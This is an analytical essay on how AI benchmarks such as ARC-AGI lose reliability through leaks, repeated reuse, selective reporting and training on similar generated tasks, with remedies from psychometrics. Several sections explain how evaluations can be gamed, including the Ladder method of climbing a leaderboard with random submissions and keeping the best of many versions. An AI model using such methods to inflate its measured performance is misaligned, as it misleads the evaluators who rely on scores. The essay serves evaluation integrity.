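Psychologists have long dealt with leaks, because people who take a test on different days can tell each other the questions. Sommer and Arendasy review what happens when test developers keep using leaked items. The items become easier, but they also discriminate less well between able and weaker test-takers. Suppose that 80% of able people and 40% of less able people can solve an item. If half of each group has memorised the answer, 90% of the able group and 70% of the other will get it right, so the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20.

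Answers to leaked items also become correlated for reasons unrelated to ability, since someone who has seen one leaked item has often seen others. Scores may correlate more strongly with long-term memory, which makes a reasoning test partly a memory test. Gains on alternate forms are different, because people learn a method and still have to apply it. Leaks are also unfair, because not everyone knows that a test reuses its items or is willing to memorise them.

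If a fifth of a test's tasks and answers end up in an AI system's training data, a system that could otherwise solve half of the tasks will score 60%, and one that could solve 90% will score 92%, so the weaker system gains more. However, a leak to one company raises only that company's scores unless the tasks spread further.

ARC Prize's results list 38 model releases by 14 organisations between June and November 2026. If ARC Prize tested all of them on semi-private tasks, as its policy suggests, it exposed those tasks to 14 organisations in under six months. Even if each organisation had only a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one did would be about 25%.

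Publishers of human tests reduce the damage from leaks by not giving everyone the same items. According to Sommer and Arendasy, computerised adaptive tests resist leaks better than fixed ones, and publishers can also rotate several parallel pools of items. Both methods need far more items, which are expensive to write. ARC Prize rotates its tasks slowly, through yearly versions, and every model gets the same tasks until the next version.

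### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, ARC Prize could not test one of the most capable models available because of the rule against data retention. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests, as when an attacker keeps rewording a request until one version gets past the safeguards. By default, no employee could read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers could in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged possible harm. The company logged every access.

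ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the organization said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

Anthropic later wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never would. If so, the tasks would probably have been safe. But ARC Prize had no way to check this, and a company that stores the tasks for a month can lose them to a thief or mix them into a dataset by mistake. Zero retention also rests on a promise that outsiders can't easily verify, but it leaves much less opportunity for theft or mistakes. An exception for Anthropic would also have made it harder to hold other companies to the rule.

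Businesses with much more money at stake had the same objection. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the new models and that Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of them. On 1 September Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud storage. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention.

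ARC Prize's results now include Fable 5, with 98.5% on version 1 and 89.2% on version 2 but no score on version 3. The list gives each model's release date but not its test date, so the September terms are the most likely explanation for how ARC Prize could test it, not a confirmed one. Until then, people had to rely on unverified results on public tasks, such as the 99% that Zeng and colleagues reported for a harness that used Fable 5 together with an older Claude model. An organiser that keeps its tasks secret can test a commercial model only if the developer's terms allow it, and the developer sets those terms for other reasons.

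### The best of many attempts

Even if nothing leaks, a private test becomes less reliable the more often people use it. Part of the reason is luck. If a system can solve a proportion p of all possible tasks, its score on n randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

On 120 tasks with p at one half, this is 4.6 percentage points. A record is the highest of many scores, so it is probably too high, as in regressional Goodhart. If many entries are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of them will on average beat its true level by the following amounts:

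| Number of entries | Average excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 11 |
| 15,154 | 18 |

The last row uses the number of entries that ARC Prize received in its 2025 competition. Luck must have added far less than 18 points to the winning score of 24%, because those entries differed in quality and were not independent. Similar programs tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If the errors of 100 entries have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the average excess falls from 11 points to 5.

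Organisers can remove this effect by choosing the winner on one set of tasks and then scoring it on another. Kaggle, which hosts the ARC competitions, does roughly this. Entrants see a provisional ranking during a contest, and a separate set of hidden tasks decides the final ranking.

Feedback can do more harm than luck, because developers can use each score to improve their next entry. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) gave an extreme example in *The Reusable Holdout*. They generated data with 10,000 random attributes and labelled each case by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no program could predict the labels of new cases with more than 50% accuracy. They then picked attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both the training data and the test data. A program that used 500 of these attributes scored 63% on the test data, although its true accuracy was 50%.

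Their remedy was to limit what developers learn from the test. When a developer asks for a score, the tester compares the program's results on the training data and the test data. If the two are close, the tester reports only the training result, which the developer already knows. Otherwise, the tester reports the test result with random noise added. The researchers proved that a tester can answer an enormous number of requests this way, provided that only a limited number of them uncover overfitting. In their example, the scores reported this way correctly showed that the program was no better than chance.

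Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that an entrant can climb a competition leaderboard without looking at the questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sets of random answers. Some sets will score slightly above half by luck. The entrant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, so that all 100 sets are now slightly better than chance on this test. The entrant then answers each question by majority vote of the 100 sets. The combined answers will score about 60% on these questions and 50% on any others.

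Blum and Hardt proposed announcing a new score only when an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Most random entries then reveal nothing. They proved that the leaderboard's error grows very slowly with the number of entries, roughly as the cube root of log(kn) ÷ n, where k is the number of entries and n is the number of test questions. For a test as small as ARC's, the guarantee is almost useless. With 120 tasks and 15,154 entries, the formula gives an error of 49 percentage points, before any constant factor. The real error would almost certainly be far smaller, but the proof does not rule out a large one.

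Random answers don't work on ARC tasks, because nobody can guess a whole grid. A developer could still try many versions of a system and keep whichever scored best. ARC Prize therefore tells companies that its evaluations are not a development tool and not to expect repeated rounds of testing and adjustment.

### Why reuse has done less harm than theory allows

Researchers who looked for this kind of overfitting in heavily reused tests found little. Models ranked in almost the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet test as on the original. Recht and colleagues (2019) also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, another popular collection of images. Each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If years of reuse had inflated the gains, both figures should have been below 1.

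*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared provisional and final results in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants had submitted repeatedly to the provisional leaderboard, often with prize money at stake.

One reason is that competitors rarely behave like the attackers in the proofs, because they want programs that also work on the final test. Mania and colleagues (2019) offered another in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They found that ImageNet models agreed with one another much more than their accuracy alone would predict, which makes a high score by luck less likely, as in the example of correlated entries above.

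These results are reassuring about rankings on large tests. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the best of 100 equally good, independent models would score only about half a point above its true level by chance, compared with 11 points on 120 tasks. The results are less relevant to leaks than to reuse, because the ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of labelled pictures, whereas a language model learns from much of the internet, which may include the test itself.

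### Selective reporting and privileged access

Companies can also exploit luck by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Users write the questions, so there is no fixed set to leak. But the site let some companies test several unreleased models privately and publish only the result they liked. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed how much this practice helped.

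On a test of 120 tasks, the best of 27 equally good, independent versions would score about 9 points above its true level. The effect on Chatbot Arena could be larger or smaller, because the site uses a different scale and collects thousands of votes. A company can also use private testing to learn what voters like and then train for it.

ARC Prize publishes the result for a model that is already public within 30 days of finishing the test, and no sponsor can delay or withdraw it. For an unreleased model, the 30 days start when the company releases it. A company that had several versions tested and released only the best could keep the other scores unpublished. The publication deadline alone would not prevent this, but ARC Prize discourages it by refusing to serve as a development tool.

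A company may also have seen the supposedly private items. This concern arose with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the project, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

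Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted the organisation should have been more open. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch AI held back as a check. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material it could access. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it without running its own test.

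The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That does not prove OpenAI cheated in December, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested, it probably used less computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But access to the problems can help a company even if it keeps them all out of the training data. Its researchers could see which areas of mathematics come up and train the model on those, or use the problems to choose between versions of the model. Outsiders could not tell whether any of this had happened, which is reason enough for ARC Prize to refuse its sponsors access.

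### Secret items of a familiar kind

Developers can't see the items in a private test set, but they can still know what kind of items it contains. ARC Prize publishes hundreds of grid puzzles and 25 games so that developers know what to expect, and the hidden tasks follow the same format and rely on the same core knowledge. Developers can therefore train on the test task by making similar puzzles, as NVARC did with 103,000. This raises scores on both the hidden and public tasks.

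The score model shows why comparing the two scores cannot detect such practice. Let m be the advantage from having memorised public items. Then

public score = 0.8g + 0.5s + m + error

private score = 0.8g + 0.5s + error

If the public and private sets are equally hard, the expected gap between a model's scores on them is m, the gain from memorising public tasks, because general ability (g) and test-specific skill (s) raise both scores equally. If a developer raises s by 2 without memorising any tasks, both scores rise by one point and the gap stays at zero. Raising g by 1.25 would have the same effect.

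Suppose a system scores 40% on both the public and private test sets. If its developer adds the public answers to its training data, it might score 95% on the public tasks and still 40% on the private ones, and ARC Prize would reject the result. If the developer instead trains it on a million similar puzzles, it might score 80% on both and pass. A system whose reasoning had improved could also score 80% on both, and so could one trained on both sets after the private tasks had leaked.

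ARC Prize's policy begins from the principle that "the test taker must not know what the test will be". Keeping the test items secret is not enough to satisfy this principle, because a developer with a thousand sample puzzles knows a great deal about the test without having seen the exact items. That knowledge can be enough to remove the novelty that a test of fluid reasoning depends on.

ARC Prize has the revenue rule because it reasons that companies with large sales are under commercial pressure to build models that work on many different tasks, and so are less likely to overfit to one benchmark. The rule does keep out systems that can only solve ARC puzzles, but a large company could still build a model that serves its customers well and also train it on a million practice puzzles. This training would cost the company very little, and a record score would bring it good publicity.

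Hiding the kind of puzzle as well would offer more protection. An organiser could write tasks in a format that no developer had seen and reveal it only after testing. Developers could not prepare specifically for such a test, although their models might still have met something similar by chance. The organiser could use each format this way only once, because people need to know what the puzzles were like to judge what a score means, and developers would then know too.

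## What freshly generated tasks protect against

An organiser who can't keep a test secret forever can regularly replace its tasks. They can generate new items with a program, collect problems that people have only just written, or release a new version with a different kind of task. Each method makes answers to the old tasks useless. The methods differ in how much a developer can still prepare for, and in how easy it is to compare scores from before and after the change.

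### How a program writes a matrix item

Psychologists began generating test items by computer because writing them by hand is slow and writers often misjudge how hard they are. Sommer and Arendasy report correlations ranging from below 0.10 to 0.80 between experts' predictions of an item's difficulty and its real difficulty. Writers have particular trouble with items that are too hard for them.

The designer of a generator has to know which features make an item hard. Psychologists call these features radicals, and in a matrix they are mainly the rules. Surface features that should not affect difficulty, such as which shapes follow the rules, are called incidentals. Items with the same radicals but different incidentals are called clones and should be equally hard.

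Blum and Holling (2018), in *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package*, describe a free program that writes matrices with two rows and two columns. The top left cell contains a figure made of connected lines, with a trapezium and a dot attached. The program changes this figure by one set of steps to get the cell on its right and by another to get the cell below. The test-taker has to combine both sets to find the missing cell. Suppose the designer chooses three rules:

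- Reflection: the figure flips top to bottom on the way right, and left to right on the way down.
- Subtraction: one line disappears on the way right, and a different line on the way down.
- Dot movement: the dot travels along one line on the way right, and along two on the way down.

The missing figure is therefore flipped both ways and lacks both lines, and its dot has travelled along three lines.

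To predict how hard such an item is, Blum and Holling gave 23 generated items to 307 people and estimated how much each rule adds to the difficulty. An item's predicted difficulty is the sum for its rules, which here is

1.14 (reflection) + 0.61 (subtraction) + 0.36 (dot movement) = 2.11

Difficulty is measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of failing. An item with dot movement alone has a difficulty of 0.36, which is 1.75 logits lower than the three-rule item. Someone with a 90% chance of solving the easier item has about a 61% chance of solving the harder one.

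The program then picks the incidentals. The figure can start in eight orientations, flipped or unflipped, with the trapezium in eight positions and the dot at any of six corners. That makes 8 × 2 × 8 × 6 = 768 distinct clones.

### How well the predictions work

The predicted difficulties of Blum and Holling's items correlated 0.74 with the observed ones, so the rules accounted for 55% of the variation. But the model had nine adjustable weights and only 23 items to fit, and nine irrelevant features would have accounted for about 41% by chance. One type of rule, rotating the trapezium, had added between 1.27 and 1.61 to the difficulty of handmade items in an earlier study, but it added almost nothing to the difficulty of the generated items. Blum and Holling could not explain the change.

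Other generators have done better, and the evidence for them is stronger. In studies with 120 to 320 items, Sommer and Arendasy report correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 for generators built by a method that Arendasy helped develop. The method adds a quality check that removes features likely to make an item hard for the wrong reasons. Test developers who use it discard at most 1% of the items after trying them on people, compared with 10% to 30% for generators that fill in fixed templates. When predictions are this good, a developer can use new items without trying them out, and add a few items to the test to make up for the small loss of precision.

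Adding up the difficulties of an item's separate rules predicts the item's difficulty surprisingly well. Carpenter and colleagues' theory of matrix reasoning implies that a test-taker who misses any one rule cannot solve the item, so the chances of finding each rule should be multiplied. Preuß and Preckel (2025), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, compared adding with multiplying using the answers of 633 people, most of them from schools and clubs for the gifted. On 18 items, the difficulties predicted by addition correlated 0.91 with the observed ones, against 0.70 for multiplication. Both models had many weights for so few items, but this limitation applied equally to each.

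Preuß and Preckel also found that overlapping or merging the figures added more to an item's difficulty than any of the rules did. A designer who assumed that overlap doesn't affect difficulty would produce clones of very unequal difficulty.

### Sharing out a pool of items

A generator can supply enough items to give each person a different test. Everyone who takes a fixed 20-item test sees the same items. If each person instead gets 20 items at random from a pool of 400, each item reaches only about one person in twenty, and any two people share about one item on average.

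Computerised adaptive tests choose items to suit each person, which can undo some of this protection. Each test starts with no information about the person, so always picking the most informative item would give everyone the same first item. Test developers prevent this with exposure control, which makes the choice partly random. *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python* describes software that offers the simplest form, which draws the next item at random from several candidates.

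*Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA* describes a more gradual form, in a design that researchers have proposed for PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds. The computer gives every unused item a weight:

weight = (1 − s) × random number + s × information

Here s is the share of the test the student has completed, and information is how much the item would reveal about the student's ability. The random number lies between zero and the highest information value of any unused item. Suppose two items remain, with information values of 0.9 and 0.5. At the start of the test, they are equally likely to have the higher weight. Halfway through, the less informative item has a 15% chance, and three-quarters of the way through it has no chance. Chance therefore matters most early on, when the estimate of ability is too rough for a careful choice to help much.

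Some publishers already use adaptive matrix tests. *Metric Quality of Intelligence Tests in Spain* ranks one called Matrices-TAI among the best of the tests it covers. But when a pool's items are generated from templates, Sommer and Arendasy point out that a leaked template compromises every item made from it. The number of templates in practical use has ranged from six to about 60, so a pool of thousands of items may contain only a few dozen different problems.

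Organisers of AI benchmarks could also give each company its own subset of tasks, but scores would be less precise. Every commercial model that takes version 3 of ARC-AGI plays the same 55 semi-private games. If ARC Prize gave each company a random 11 of them, each company would see a fifth as many games, but the random selection would make scores about 2.2 times as noisy. That is a poor trade when games are made by hand, but a generator could make enough games for each company that almost no precision would be lost.

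### New items do not prevent practice

An experiment by Jendryczko and colleagues shows that new items do little to prevent practice effects. People took a matrix test seven times and improved considerably, even though they got new items each time. The items came from a generator called MatrixDeveloper. Its designers treat six rules as radicals (features that affect difficulty) and the colour, shape and number of the symbols as incidentals (features that don't).

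The number of items a generator can produce is a poor guide to how much protection it offers. Blum and Holling's nine rules allow 79 combinations, because some of the rules exclude one another. With 768 clones of each combination, the program can write 60,672 items. Nobody could memorise all the answers, but anyone who has learned the nine rules can solve the items.

AI developers can train a model on every combination of ingredients that a task generator uses, even when there are thousands. Barrett and colleagues' Procedurally Generated Matrices have 29 basic ingredients, and each item uses one to four of them, which gives at most 27,840 combinations. The training set contains 1.2 million matrices, enough for about 43 examples of each combination. This helps explain why networks did much better on new items of the familiar kind than on items with unfamiliar colours and sizes.

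Generators of test items for people are also easy to obtain. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* is a tutorial for a program that creates Raven-like matrices along with plausible wrong answers. *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* describes 220 items built from six rules. The program and the item bank are useful to researchers who cannot afford a commercial test, but anyone about to take one can also use them to practice.

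### The same program tests and trains

Task generators have become more important to AI researchers for training than for testing. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, geometry, games and other subjects. Each comes with a program that checks answers, and users can adjust the difficulty. The researchers present the collection as a tool for both training and testing.

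The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. This takes many problems with checkable answers, which generators produce. Newer collections are even larger. *TRON* (2026) has 520 generators of visual puzzles and raises the difficulty of each as the model improves. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses broad collections of generated problems for another form of training, in which the model learns from completed problems.

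Generators also exist for ARC itself. In *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024), Michael Hodel published re-arc, which contains a separate generator for each of the 400 original training tasks. For the task in which a diagonal line bounces off an obstacle, for example, such a generator can draw any number of new grids with new lines and obstacles. But these grids all follow the old rule, so they are clones in the psychologists' sense. A test made from re-arc would show whether a system knew 400 published rules, not whether it could discover another one.

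A language model can write new rules as well. ARC Prize's report on version 3, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a simple method: ask a model for more tasks like the public ones, have it solve them, check the solutions, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. ARC Prize thinks this can produce millions of tasks, enough to cover the kinds of puzzle in the test so densely that a model hardly has to adapt to anything new. A public generator makes this easier, but a developer with enough sample tasks doesn't need one.

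### How far training on generated puzzles transfers

Training on generated puzzles would be less of a problem for a reasoning test if it improved reasoning in general. Experiments with small models suggest that it does, modestly.

*RLVE* (2025) took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already had extensive reasoning training, and trained it further on problems from 400 generators. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training instead, with more than three times as much computing power, raised the average by only 0.49 points. This comparison separates the effect of the generated problems from the effect of longer training. The gain was also larger than in the working memory experiments on adults, where the gain on other tests was about zero.

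Without such a comparison, a gain is hard to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen maths model with random rewards. Its score on a standard maths test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. The random rewards can't have taught it any mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. A researcher who had trained the same model on logic puzzles and seen its maths score rise by 20 points might have credited the puzzles.

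Transfer to harder puzzles can also be poor. *Enigmata* (2025) introduced generators for 36 kinds of puzzle and used them to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 32.8% on version 1 of ARC-AGI and 0.6% on version 2, which has the same format but more complicated rules. Almost every model did badly on version 2 at the time, so the low score doesn't prove that the training had taught only narrow skills. But anyone who had seen only the version 1 score would have badly overestimated how well the model would handle the more complicated rules.

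These experiments suggest that practice on varied puzzles raises general ability (g in the score model) a little and test-specific skill (s) much more. The ratio probably depends on how varied the puzzles are. A developer who trains a model on 400 kinds of problem has a better claim to be teaching it reasoning than one who trains it on grids alone. The ratio may also differ for the largest models, whose developers rarely publish experiments of this kind.

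### Problems with a date on them

Some benchmarks collect problems that people write for other reasons, and record when each one appeared. A model that finished training in January cannot have memorised a problem first published in March.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming contest problems and records when each was published, so that a user can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. A coding model from DeepSeek, released in late 2023, did much worse on problems that the contest site LeetCode published after the model's release than on earlier ones. Several other models showed no such drop at that date, so the drop was probably not just because the newer problems were harder.

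*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. It found strong signs that models had already seen the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American contest for school students that AI companies often used as a benchmark. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) draws on recent contests, research papers and news articles. Its organisers planned to add questions every month and replace the whole test about every six months, and they delayed releasing the newest questions.

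Fresh problems offer this protection only if they were published after a model's training data ends. To compare a model whose training data ends in January with one whose data ends in June, an evaluator has to discard everything published before July. That may leave few problems, since a contest such as the AIME has only 15 in each paper. Developers also update their models and don't always say when the training data ends.

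New batches may also differ in difficulty. An evaluator can correct for this by also testing an older model that cannot have seen either batch, as in an audit test. But the correction is only as precise as the older model's scores, which are noisy when the batches are small.

A newly written problem can still be of a familiar type. Contest problems follow conventions, and decades of old ones are available for practice. That is acceptable in a test of contest mathematics, which is supposed to reward study. A test of fluid reasoning that relied on recent problems would need a steady supply of problems that nobody knew how to practise for, and no contest provides one. Some of LiveBench's reasoning questions are logic puzzles written by a program, so replacing them every few months would only produce more puzzles of the same type.

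### Making a new kind of task

A new format protects best against training on the test task, because developers have no practice problems for it yet. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year, but not every version has brought a new format.

Version 2 kept the grid puzzles of version 1, so developers could keep using the methods and practice data they had built. For version 3, ARC Prize set up a small game studio, and its report on the test describes how the studio tried to keep the games from resembling each other or existing ones. One check is whether a single program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of their separate solutions. If each solution takes 100 lines, the games are too similar when a program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both. The idea is that such a short program must be reusing the same rules.

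ARC Prize also made the private games different in kind from the public ones, with a wider range of mechanics and little overlap. This addresses a weakness of ordinary private test sets, whose hidden items are usually the same kind as the public ones. Version 2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while version 3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, so developers have much less to imitate.

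The difference between the sets also makes public scores harder to interpret, and ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The report calls the private games significantly more difficult, while the testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on the semi-private games fits the report better.

New formats are expensive. The studio found that thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. It also had to test people again, because a human baseline from grid puzzles doesn't apply to games. ARC Prize tried 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people attempted each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. If everyone came once, the attendance fees were between $56,000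 and $68,000, not much more than the $48,000 that one test of GPT-6 Astra could cost. Most of the expense of a new version is therefore probably in designing it.

In return, ARC Prize got a test that separated people from machines for only a few months, until it reported Astra's results in September.

### Choosing tasks that current models fail

Designers of a new benchmark version usually look for tasks that existing AI systems can't do. *ARC-AGI-3* states that the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human abilities, which changes as AI improves. A survey of research on the benchmark, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), likewise describes each version as a response to limitations revealed by progress on the previous one.

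Building a test from tasks that current models fail is a sensible way to find out what AI still lacks, but it biases the scores. Suppose two equally able models can each do a different, randomly chosen half of all possible kinds of task. If a designer with access to only the first model builds a test from the kinds it fails, that model scores 0%. The second, released a month later, scores about 50%, which looks like a huge advance even though neither model is better.

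Real models resemble one another more than that, which makes the effect smaller. ARC Prize's report also describes removing games that people could not finish or that random play could win, not games that a particular model had won. The selection was mostly in the choice of format. Still, the first scores on a test built around current weaknesses will tend to underestimate how well models handle unfamiliar problems in general, and some of the later rise will be a return to the models' usual level.

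The bias affects comparisons with people too. ARC Prize keeps only tasks that some people can solve, and leaves out the kinds that are easy for models and hard for people. A test made up of problems that models solve and most people can't would make people look incapable. Neither test would give a fair estimate of the overall difference between people and models.

### Putting versions on one scale

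A score of 50% on one version has no fixed relationship to 50% on the next. Versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI count solved puzzles, but version 3 scores efficiency. For each level a player completes, the score is

(human baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

up to a limit slightly above the human level, and later levels count for more. A player who finishes every level of every game with twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%. On version 2, 25% means failing three-quarters of the puzzles.

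Psychologists convert scores from one test to another by linking the tests, which requires something that both share, such as common items. If the new test includes 20 items from the old one, a difference in how the two groups of test-takers do on those 20 reflects a difference between the groups, and any remaining difference in scores reflects the difficulty of the tests. But this method requires the organiser to reuse old items, which may have leaked, and it doesn't work when the format changes from puzzles to games.

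The other option is to give both tests to the same models, which is how Epoch AI's index combines dozens of benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 80% on an old test and 20% on a new one. On the index's S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, the model's capability is 1.386 units above the old test's difficulty and 1.386 below the new test's, so the new test is 2.77 units harder. A second model that scores 95% on the old test is 2.94 units above that test's difficulty, so it should score about 54% on the new one.

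If the second model scores 10% instead, the link has failed. Its developer may have trained it on the old kind of task, or the two tests may measure different abilities. Linking assumes that the new test is harder by the same amount for everyone, and training on the test task breaks this assumption. NVARC's program is an extreme case. It produces only grids, so no conversion could predict how well it would play a game.

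Publishers of Raven's tests avoided part of this problem when they replaced old norms and added harder items, because they kept the same format and could test a new sample of the population. There is no comparable population of AI models to sample. An organiser can run last year's models on this year's test, but only while companies keep those models available.

### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release its fourth version in the first quarter of 2027, about a year after the third. Faisal reports that it will address what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe the fourth version's subject as open-ended innovation.

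Such a test will be hard to score because a new idea, unlike the answer to a grid puzzle or the winning state of a game, may be good in a way the test's designers did not foresee. Human judges could recognise that, but their marking would be slower and less consistent. An automatic checker would be cheaper and could work for tasks such as finding a better algorithm, where anyone can verify the result.

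An automatic checker would also make the tasks easier to train on. If ARC Prize can score invention exactly, a developer who can produce similar tasks can use the same kind of scoring as a training reward. The defence would then depend on how hard it is to produce similar tasks. That may be harder for invention than for grids, but developers learned to do it for grids and, if they also did it for games, they learned faster the second time.

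### What each method gives up

| | Task generator | Dated problems | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Worthless if the generator makes enough items | Worthless for models older than the problems | Worthless until the new items leak |
| Training on the test task | No protection once developers know the generator | Little, since old problems serve as practice | Strong at first, then fades |
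| Lucky high scores | Organiser can rescore on thousands of items | Organiser can rescore on the next small batch | Limited by the number of handmade tasks |
| Main cost | Designing and checking the program once | Collecting and checking problems continually | New designs and new tests on people |
| Comparability over time | Good if clones are equally hard | Fair, with a correction for difficulty | Poor |

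A task generator is the best protection against lucky scores. With 10,000 items instead of 120, the standard error for a system that can solve half of all such items falls from 4.6 percentage points to 0.5. The organiser can also rescore a winning entry on new items, which exposes any advantage gained by trying many versions on the same test. These benefits remain even if every developer has trained on items from the generator, so generated tests work well for measuring a known skill.

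The new format is the only one of the three that helps much in measuring how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, and it helps most when it is first used. Organisers could combine it with a generator by building the program in secret, testing every available model on thousands of its items, and only then publishing it. With that many items, luck would hardly matter, and no developer could have trained for the task on purpose. But organisers could not test a model released the following year on the same terms, because its developer would have had the generator for months.
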